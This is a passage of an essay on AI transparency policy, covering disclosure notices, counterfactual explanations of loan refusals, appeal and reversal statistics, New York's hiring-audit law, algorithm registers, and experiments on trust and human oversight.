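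This conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's finding that a favourable attitude to technology reduced the loss of trust without removing it. Perhaps what is normal in an occupation matters more than what an individual likes. If so, the programmers' reactions are a poor guide to those of loan applicants, who may use AI every day and still find it strange that a lender uses it on them. How people react to a decision about themselves also differs from how far they trust a colleague or a designer.

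How people respond to disclosure of AI use depends on its timing and detail. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested a public health message on 1,500 people. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of its information, but the institution kept its credibility. If people learned about the AI use afterwards, they considered the source less trustworthy. An organisation that expects its AI use to be discovered therefore has a self-interested reason to disclose it at the start.

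In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) found that a detailed account of AI use lowered news readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe, while a one-line notice did not. Both versions led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed one had a larger effect. A publisher would see the lost trust as a drawback, but a lawmaker who wants readers to check sources may accept it. However, interviews in the study suggested that readers checked mainly because a topic interested them.

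### The case for a mandatory rule

If organisations lose trust or sales by disclosing their use of AI, and competitors that stay silent do not, they have a reason to stay silent too. Honest organisations then either accept the loss or stop disclosing, and voluntary disclosure breaks down. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes a memo in which Business Insider's editor-in-chief allowed journalists to draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers.

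*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this choice for people who post content on a platform. Viewers value labelled AI content at only a fraction of its quality, and apply a further discount if the platform catches a creator who hid the AI use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video is worth 100 to its creator if the AI use goes undetected, 80 with a label, and 40 after the further discount for being caught. Hiding the AI use is then the better choice unless the chance of detection is above one in three. A fine of 20 lowers that threshold to one in four, but a fine has no effect if the platform never detects hidden AI use.

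Audiences don't seem to take silence about AI use as an admission of it. If they did, that would also remove the advantage of staying silent. When Gallegos and colleagues showed participants a message with no label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

A mandatory rule can remove the competitive disadvantage of disclosing AI use, because every organisation that uses AI then faces the same loss of trust. It does not prevent that loss, since trust also fell when disclosure was mandatory. Schilke and Reimann warn in their follow-up that a mandate needs robust enforcement, or those who comply will carry the burden while others evade it.

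Regulators can detect some uses of AI more easily than others. A lender's scoring model leaves behind contracts, logs and scores, so an inspector can establish whether the lender used it. A journalist who asks a chatbot to tidy three paragraphs leaves little evidence in the text. The case for requiring disclosure is therefore much stronger for decision systems than for AI-assisted writing.

### When some material has no label

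Incomplete labelling can mislead people about everything that carries no label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw every AI image labelled. For a third group, the researchers made one in three labels wrong, leaving some AI images unlabelled and marking some human-made ones as AI-generated.

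As lawmakers would hope, people rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% without a label). But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have taken an AI label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels at all.

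Fact-checking researchers call the second mistake the implied truth effect. Once some items carry warnings, people assume that the others have passed a check. This makes an unlabelled fake look more credible, which gives anyone spreading false claims a reason to evade labelling. The effect may not extend to text, since an earlier study of headlines by Altay and Gilardi did not find it.

People still relied on labels when some were wrong. Participants also could not judge how reliable the labelling was. Of those who saw only correct labels, 67.3% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) likewise found no evidence that people could reliably tell AI-generated faces from human-made ones, so viewers may not detect a labelling error.

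One possible remedy is to label authentic material as well. YouTube already marks some videos as captured with a camera. Adena and colleagues found that crediting the agency lowered by about four percentage points the share of people who mistook the real photograph for an AI image, which suggests a modest benefit. No one has yet tested whether such labels also make people warier of unlabelled material.

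Loan applicants could make the same inference. If some lenders send notices and others are exempt because an officer glances at each file, an applicant who gets no notice may conclude that a person weighed her case. Participants in these experiments did not judge loan refusals, but the risk is another reason to require notice whenever a lender uses a model.

### What to expect from a notice

A notice is most useful when it corrects a false belief while the person can still change what they do. The customers in the sales experiment could decline to buy. A loan applicant has fewer options, particularly if every lender nearby uses a model. If she gets the notice before she applies, she can look for a lender that doesn't use one. After a refusal, it is more useful to tell her that she can ask for a loan officer and how to do so.

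Our lender should therefore put one plain sentence about its use of AI beside the button that submits the application, and repeat it in the refusal letter with a link for requesting a review. This design is a reasonable guess based on the evidence about prominence and timing. The studies by Gallegos and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues varied the wording of labels, but neither tested a notice that offered a remedy. The lender could test the link cheaply by including it in a random half of its refusal letters and counting the review requests from each half.

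A notice that AI is involved will not make people resist a persuasive message or let them judge whether a model is accurate or fair, even if everyone reads it. For example, if a lender has recorded an applicant's salary wrongly, she will learn from the notice that a model assessed her, but not that it used the wrong figure.

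## Explanations, appeals and public records: who uses them

If a lender refuses someone a loan after recording her salary wrongly, she needs to know which facts the model used. She can learn this from an explanation, but the refusal stands until she appeals and someone at the lender agrees with her. Published audits and registers are also useful only if people read them, and the readers are rarely the people the decisions are about.

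### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender refuses her a loan of €8,000 (all the details are invented). It could send her a list of main factors:

> The main factors in our decision were your monthly income (€2,300), your existing loan repayments (€600 a month) and a missed payment in March.

Or it could send a counterfactual explanation, the form that the CJEU suggested:

> We would have granted the loan if your monthly income had been €2,600 instead of €2,300 and the rest of your application had stayed the same.

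She can use the list to check the facts. If she did pay in March, a bank statement will prove it. But she can't tell how much each factor counted, so she doesn't know whether correcting the March entry would have got her the loan. If the lender had named the factors without the figures, she also couldn't have discovered a wrong salary.

The counterfactual gives her a target. If she expects a pay rise to €2,650 in the autumn, she knows when to reapply, provided the lender hasn't changed its model. The counterfactual can also be the better basis for an appeal. If she already earns €2,650, it shows her that the lender has the wrong figure and that the right one would have changed the result. But if the mistake is the missed payment, the counterfactual doesn't mention it, and she could spend a year trying to earn €300 more a month when a bank statement would have been enough.

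Most refusals have several true counterfactuals. The same model might have approved her with lower repayments, a smaller loan or a clean record in March. The lender chooses which one to send, and a lender that wants to avoid appeals has a reason to cite her income rather than the disputed payment. A letter that lists the factors with their recorded values and adds a counterfactual would make this kind of selection harder.

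Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, expected them to help people challenge decisions as well as adapt to them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far that holds, and cites Taylor's objection that explanations of algorithms can overlook context or miss what really made the difference. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) raises the more basic problem that advice on how to reverse a refusal, such as paying off other loans first, assumes the refusal was right and the applicant would not have repaid. An applicant who thinks she would have repaid needs evidence against the decision, and the lender has little incentive to give her any.

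An accurate explanation can still give useless advice. If the applicant's income and her repayments were each enough to cause a refusal, a letter that mentions only her income is true, but she will be refused again after her pay rise. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests for this problem in explanations that language models write when an access-control system denies someone's request. One model checks whether the stated reasons are true of the case and, separately, whether the system would allow the request if the person changed only those facts. Another model lists every change that the explanation tells the person to make or suggests making. Before posting a letter, our lender could run a similar check by changing the facts the letter names and rerunning the scoring model. That would catch bad advice, but it would not detect that the salary used in the decision was wrong.

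### Whether people use an explanation

The most informative experiment would give people a mix of correct and incorrect refusals, explain some of them, and record which ones people contest. Much of the research measures people's opinions instead.

In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant said "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another remark was that an explanation might make a person realise there was no reason to appeal. That saves everyone a pointless appeal if the refusal was right, but it can leave an error uncorrected if the explanation merely sounds plausible. For example, an applicant who half remembers a late payment last spring may well accept "a missed payment in March" without checking her bank statement. The participants' remarks are opinions, so they don't show how often a plausible explanation stops a justified appeal. Participants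 also pointed out that people may not understand an explanation, or may receive it at a bad time.

People are poor judges of their own understanding, which makes surveys about explanations hard to interpret. In *Information That Matters* (2024), 24 people asked researchers questions about an automated decision system and received explanations. Before they received any, only four said they did not understand the system well. Yet when participants explained their ratings, some could give far more detail than others. A lender that asks customers whether its letter was clear could therefore get high scores from people who couldn't use it. It would learn more by giving a few customers a sample letter with a deliberate factual error, along with the true details, and seeing who finds the error.

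Refused applicants also want to know what to do next. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) asked people to choose between explanations with and without advice on what to do. The four loan scenarios in which participants chose advice most often were all refusals. Three of the four in which they chose it least often were approvals, and a few participants saw no need for any explanation of an approval. Instructions in a refusal letter therefore suit what applicants want, but the advice has to fit the reason for the refusal. If the lender has made a mistake, the right next step is an appeal, and tips on improving their finances would mislead applicants.

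### How many people appeal

American health insurance provides large-scale data on what people do after a refusal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses the figures that insurers must report to the federal government. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers privately run plans for people on Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans, and compares them with traditional Medicare, which the government runs.

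| Type of denial | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, bills for in-network care already given, 2024 | about 85 million | about 0.3% | about a third |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval before care, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests for approval before care, 2022 | about 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

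The HealthCare.gov figure understates people's willingness to appeal. Many of those denials concern duplicate bills, missing information and other paperwork problems that few people would bother to appeal. Administrative reasons made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave and "other" made up 36%, while only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal, which is about thirty times the rate per denied bill.

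People appeal more often when an insurer refuses approval in advance. A likely reason is that the patient is still waiting for the treatment and has a doctor who supports it. Loan applicants are also waiting for something, but they have nobody with professional knowledge supporting them.

Some patients do not appeal because they do not know they have the right. When an insurer rejects an appeal, the patient can often take the case to an independent reviewer. In the same survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with HealthCare.gov-type plans, only 34% knew of this right. Insurers reported at least 5,881 of these external appeals in 2024, about 4% of the denials they had upheld.

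Social media users in the EU have a comparable right under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets them challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or make content harder to find. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million such decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The Commission did not report the total number of decisions platforms made over that period, so its figures don't give an appeal rate.

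Users can also go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, takes cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, including complaints that a platform left harmful content up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

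Reversal rates also depend on what an organisation counts. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers its blogging site, Tumblr, which approved 3,255 user appeals, rejected 2,960 and set aside 1,441 as duplicates. Automattic puts the approval rate at 43%, but it would be 52% without the duplicates.

None of these insurance or platform figures separates automated decisions from human ones. Health insurers already process claims with proprietary automated systems that the public knows little about, and some use AI to review requests for approval. The figures show how people respond to a refusal from a large organisation. They probably respond to AI decisions in a similar way, because they often can't tell whether a person or an automated system refused them.

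### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Patients appealed only about 470,000 of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials. Insurers changed their decision in some 380,000 of those cases, or about four in five appeals and 9% of all denials. The appeals provide very little evidence about how many of the other 3.6 million denials were wrong.

Suppose two insurers each deny 10,000 requests, receive 100 appeals and reverse 80 of those denials. At the first, those 80 were the only wrong denials, and every patient affected appealed. At the second, 3,000 denials were wrong, but nearly all of those patients gave up or never suspected a mistake. Both insurers have a reversal rate of 80%, but 0.8% of denials were wrong at the first and 30% at the second.

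People who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, more at stake or more help, and the mix varies by setting. A low appeal rate does not always mean that only the strongest cases came forward, so it is not a reliable guide to the direction of the bias. The figures for traditional Medicare are consistent with fewer appeals meaning stronger cases. Patients appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, however, Kaiser Foundation Health Plan had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%).

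A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, in which case the insurer decided correctly on the file it had. A decision that an organisation upholds on appeal may also be wrong. KFF cites a study of four states in which independent reviewers overturned almost half of the denials that reached them.

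To find the error rate, someone has to review refusals that nobody appealed. Our lender could draw 400 of them at random and have experienced officers decide each one again without seeing the model's recommendation. If they found 40 wrong refusals, the rate would be about 10%, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The estimate would be only as good as the officers' judgement, but unlike the reversal rate, it would cover people who did not appeal.

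### From 1,000 wrong refusals to 24 corrections

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and sends each of them an explanation. Sixty percent (600) read it, half of those (300) understand it, and one in ten of those (30) appeals. If 80% of the appeals succeed, the lender corrects 24 refusals and leaves 976 in place, although it can truthfully report that four out of five justified appeals succeed.

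The next table shows what happens if the lender improves one part of the process and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Refusals corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 30 |
| Everyone reads the explanation | 40 |
| Everyone who reads it understands it | 48 |
| Half of those who understand it appeal | 120 |

Even if every applicant read and understood the explanation, the lender would correct only 80 refusals, because nine in ten people would still not appeal. The assumed 10% appeal rate is close to Medicare Advantage's. At the HealthCare.gov rate of 0.3%, the original process would correct fewer than one refusal in 1,000. The example is slightly too pessimistic in one respect, because some people appeal out of anger or desperation without understanding the explanation.

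Better wording can therefore help only a little, and the lender would gain more by making an appeal easier to start. The refusal letter could list the facts on file, with a box beside each one that the applicant can tick to mark it as wrong and open an appeal. No one knows whether that would raise the rate to 50%.

The lender could also review refusals without waiting for appeals. If officers rechecked all 4,000 refusals and caught only one in ten of the wrong ones, they would correct 100, four times as many as the appeal process does. At three minutes per refusal, this would take 200 hours, so the lender might limit the review to applicants who fell just short.

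Applicants who do appeal can still fail for reasons unrelated to their case. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies the ways a challenge can fail. A person may not know why the organisation decided as it did, may get an explanation but be unable to check it, may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or may win and see nothing corrected. Research and regulation focus heavily on the first problem. The applicant with the March payment is lucky that her own bank holds the proof. If the lender had written that her "spending pattern" indicated risk, she would have had an explanation but no way to test it.

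### New York's law on hiring tools

Public records are supposed to expose patterns that no single applicant can see, such as a hiring tool that scores women lower than equally qualified men. New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test because researchers and auditors have both checked what employers published and who looked at it.

According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless they have had it audited for bias and given the required notices. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. A candidate may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it.

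The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio, keep using the tool and still comply, although it may face liability under other laws. The drafters expected job seekers to read the audits and avoid biased employers, and employers to choose fairer tools so as not to lose applicants.

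In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to half an hour each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

The rest did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software and only one has to publish anything. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law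 did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing posted and can't tell whether the employer is evading the law.

The existing audits would have been of little use to job seekers. Students who failed to find one clicked through an average of 19 pages before giving up. Employers had put the audits in footers, in lists of frequently asked questions, and among privacy notices and diversity statements, and none of the reports explained its tables well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address,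 so nobody could compare the two.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Gerchick and colleagues add that many applicants don't state their race or sex, and that tools that appear to pass could often fail if those people were counted.

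DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the regulator, DCWP, that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published in December 2025. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached it. DCWP had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

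Relying on complaints was a weak plan even with a working helpline. A candidate can complain about a missing notice only if she knows that the employer used a tool, and she would have learned that from the notice. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

### Whether publicity deters

Local Law 144 changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had avoided automated tools altogether, although the city had not taken action against anyone. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

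A lawmaker could count employers' decision to replace the tools as a success only if the tools were worse than what replaced them. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so nobody can tell whether candidates at those companies now face more or less discrimination. The decisions of a few employers are also not enough to establish how common this reaction was.

Fear of publicity seems to have discouraged publishing at least as strongly. An employer that posts a bad ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and potential plaintiffs. Fines under Local Law 144 are at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a poor result may find it safer not to publish, especially while the city isn't checking. The American manufacturers that promised to cut toxic pollution before their first figures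 came out had less scope to withhold results, because their rule applied to a fixed list of chemicals and didn't depend on how much weight a manager gave to a score.

The incentive would change if employers had to either file every audit with the city, including the bad ones, or claim an exemption in writing. An employer that did neither would then be in violation, and an inspector could establish this without a site visit.

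### Registers and their readers

Governments also publish lists of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands and Britain have national registers in which public bodies describe their systems, and New York City publishes a yearly report on its agencies' tools. A resident who suspects that software was used in a decision about her benefits could, in principle, look up that software.

A person can find an AI tool in a public register only if the agency entered it. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to a City & State (2026) article on another of the State Comptroller's reviews. The city's technology office replied that its latest list included a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies have become more open or that they use more AI, and the length of the list doesn't show which. The same is true of the Dutch and British registers. To measure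 how complete a register is, an auditor has to find systems through a second source, such as purchasing contracts or a search of an agency's computers, and count how many of them also appear in the register.

The format of a public record affects who can use it. Platforms' reports under the DSA used to vary in file types and categories, but since early 2026 they have followed a single machine-readable template. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), this lets people compare platforms and check the reports against a separate database of individual decisions. By contrast, Gerchick and colleagues had to copy some of the tables in Local Law 144's audits by hand.

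A common format mostly benefits researchers, journalists and campaigners. A refused applicant is unlikely to download a dataset, but she may read a newspaper article by someone who did. Researchers, journalists and campaigners can find a pattern and publicise it, but they then need someone with power to act on it. KFF has for years turned the insurance figures into public reports. Yet KFF reports that the federal government, which collects the figures, has so far not used them to oversee insurers or to build tools that would help consumers compare insurers' denials.

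## Trust, acceptance and blame

Few people appeal a refusal or read an audit, but a safeguard can reassure even people who never use it. Governments often justify transparency requirements and human oversight by saying they build public trust. In most research on this, participants rate imaginary decisions. Fewer experiments record whether people use a system when their earnings depend on it.

Notices that disclose AI use tend to lower trust, but in most of the experiments below, explanations and human involvement raised it. These findings are compatible because a notice can reveal AI use that people might not have suspected, while participants in most of these experiments all knew about the system and differed in what else they learned.

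### What an explanation does to fairness ratings

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, had 4,250 German adults read official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others said the decision was fully automated. The letters also gave different reasons, or none. Participants rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale.

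Without reasons, the automated decisions scored 0.58 points lower than the human ones. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the authority followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and a counterfactual explanation | +0.74 | +1.10 |
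| The criteria and the cause of the decision | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Giving individual reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones and narrowed the gap between them to about 0.2 points. This may be because people expect more transparency from machines. In three experiments in *The Human Black-Box*, participants demanded more transparency from an algorithm than from a human decision-maker, by 0.36 to 0.73 standard deviations.

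The first row of the table shows that fairness ratings can be misleading as a measure of explanations. A sentence about "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer, although it gave applicants nothing to check. In the university case, it raised ratings by 0.51 points, three times as much as stating the actual criteria did. When an official had signed the university letter, participants did not rate individual reasons as significantly fairer than the sentence about regulations.

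Individual reasons almost eliminated the gap between human and automated decisions on university admission, but automated daycare decisions still scored 0.26 to 0.36 points lower than human ones. In the daycare case, people preferred being told the cause of the refusal to being given a counterfactual, but the difference was not significant in the other two cases.

Explanations can affect what people do as well as how they rate a decision. For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a tool the Dutch police use to advise the public. In their first experiment, 717 people saw a recommendation with an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons, both or neither. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers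 suggest that people may respond to the effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content.

Publishing an algorithm seems to increase trust less than explaining its decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared the two in cases of a refused visa application and suspected welfare fraud. Explanation had the stronger effect on trust, and some of that trust extended to the official who made the decision, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases. FORRT's replication database, in an entry also titled *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, records a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues that confirmed the effect of explanation but found that access to the algorithm mattered too. Access can be useful even if it doesn't raise trust, because outside experts need it to find errors.

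The effects also seem modest across a wider range of uses. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) asked representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, in areas that included finance, health and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description slightly increased people's willingness to let a system decide, though privacy concerns persisted. The explanation worked mainly by making people's attitudes to the system more favourable, and much less by changing their beliefs about it. Lawmakers who require explanations so that people can judge a system better should find this discouraging.

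### How much human involvement people want

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports Finnish survey experiments in a more sensitive setting, child protection, with 842 senior public administrators and 3,245 citizens. The experiments varied whether the algorithm was transparent and whether a human had discretion over the decision. Both features made automated decisions seem more legitimate, and the effects were larger among administrators, although *AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier paper on the research, had predicted that citizens would value disclosure more than civil servants did. Officials who choose safeguards based on their own reactions may therefore overestimate how much those safeguards will reassure the public.

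The amount of human involvement matters less than one might expect. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), 1,598 Americans read about decisions on where police should search people for weapons, whom a school should admit and where refugees should live. Each participant rated the fairness of one of four procedures on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | Policing | School admissions | Refugees | All three |
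|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides without an algorithm | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human uses an algorithm and always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Overall, people rated a human who usually relied on the algorithm about as highly as one who worked without it. A lender whose officers analyse only an occasional file might therefore get similar fairness ratings to one whose officers decide every case themselves. School admissions were an exception, where participants rated a purely human decision as significantly fairer. Participants rated a police officer working alone no higher than the algorithm.

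Participants preferred the procedure with the most analysis partly because they expected it to be the most accurate, whether or not human review actually improves accuracy. Expected accuracy did not explain their dislike of full automation, since they thought the algorithm was about as accurate as a human but less fair.

### What people give up for accuracy

People may support transparency in a survey but give it up for something they want more. Conjoint experiments test this by having people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much weight people give each feature.

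*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports two studies in which more than 3,000 Germans chose between algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. They were willing to give up both transparency and a role for citizens and other stakeholders in designing the algorithm for small gains in effectiveness. The studies defined effectiveness as the share of real cases that the algorithm detects, so false alarms did not count against an algorithm. People might have valued transparency more if they had imagined the police wrongly targeting their own street.

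*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people in Britain chose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. The experiment had 2,143 participants, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, but it had less influence on whether people thought the system was fair. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred a more limited human role.

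Higher accuracy, lower cost, transparency and a way to appeal all increased acceptance and perceived fairness. Human involvement did little to compensate for a system's faults. If British borrowers think the same way, our lender can't expect them to accept an inaccurate model because a loan officer is involved.

### What people do when accuracy pays

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether the chance to intervene makes people more willing to use an algorithm, and what they then do with its recommendations. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 real profiles, each with nine facts about a student, such as favourite subject and family background. A prediction close to the true rank could earn a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs.

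Before each block of five profiles, participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person. They knew both were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. The researchers had selected the recommendations so that the two never differed by more than two points on the same profile. Better advice therefore could not explain a preference for the model.

The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to delegate the prediction entirely, so that the recommendation became their answer. The other 184 could change the recommendation, which was already in the answer box, or accept it by doing nothing. Nobody learned during the experiment whether the predictions were right, just as a loan officer often doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

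Even those who had to delegate chose the model 66% of the time. The chance to make changes raised this share by seven percentage points and participants' average confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100.

However, their predictions were slightly worse when they could intervene, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when they delegated. They changed 63% of the recommendations, but were slightly less likely to change those with large errors. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 points from the truth, compared with 64% of the others. They also made smaller changes to the worst recommendations, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the others.

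A likely reason is that participants had only the same nine facts as the model. If a student had done unexpectedly well, the student's profile misled the participant as well as the model. A loan officer who can phone an applicant or ask for a payslip has a better chance of finding the error. The participants were also students, not experienced reviewers, and the loss of accuracy was small. The experiment therefore shows that people can become more willing to use a system, and more confident in the results, while the results get worse, but not that human review always makes decisions worse.

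Letting people intervene can still improve results overall if they would otherwise reject a good model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Participants' forecasts also improved. But they knew nothing about how the model worked, so transparency might have had the same effect.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus. Some saw graphs of how a prediction model used weather, time of day and other facts. Separately, the researchers varied whether people could change the model's predictions. The people whose options were limited then chose between the model and their own judgement.

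| What participants got | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| No explanation of the model | 60.2% |
| Graphs showing how the model worked | 63.9% |
| No power to change its predictions | 51.1% |
| Power to change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles | 73.9% |

Being able to make changes had a statistically significant effect, but the graphs did not. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from transparency. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them.

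In the bicycle experiment, people who could make limited changes to the model's forecasts had an average error of 109.5 bicycles, compared with 128.3 for those who could not make any. This result differs from Sele and Chugunova's because everyone in their experiment received a recommendation of similar quality, so only people's changes to it could affect accuracy. In the bicycle experiment, people could also reject the model, and those who did had to make their own forecasts, which were usually worse.

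Both results can occur at the same lender. Suppose that officers working alone get 20% of decisions wrong, the model gets 10% wrong, and officers who can adjust its recommendations get 11% wrong. If half the officers use the model when they can't adjust its recommendations, the lender makes 1,500 errors in 10,000 decisions. If 80% use it when they can, the lender makes 1,280 errors, even though the adjustments make the recommendations less accurate. Requiring every officer to follow the model would reduce the total to 1,000. Getting more people to use a model is therefore a reason for human review only where people are free to reject the model, and loan applicants rarely are.

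### Who gets the blame

A person in the loop also gives the public someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that the person nearest to an automated system may be blamed for a failure they may have had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

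The case of the USS John McCain is a good example of Elish's concern, because the Navy charged the captain despite the ship's error-prone navigation system. Uber's fatal test drive in Arizona is more complicated. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame because she had been watching television. Elish's concern still applies, because an operator's carelessness can distract attention from the decisions that made that carelessness so dangerous.

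Experiments support the idea under certain conditions. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The case where both err resembles a failed review, in which the system makes an error and the reviewer misses it. The crashes were hypothetical, though, and people may judge a wrong loan refusal differently from a death.

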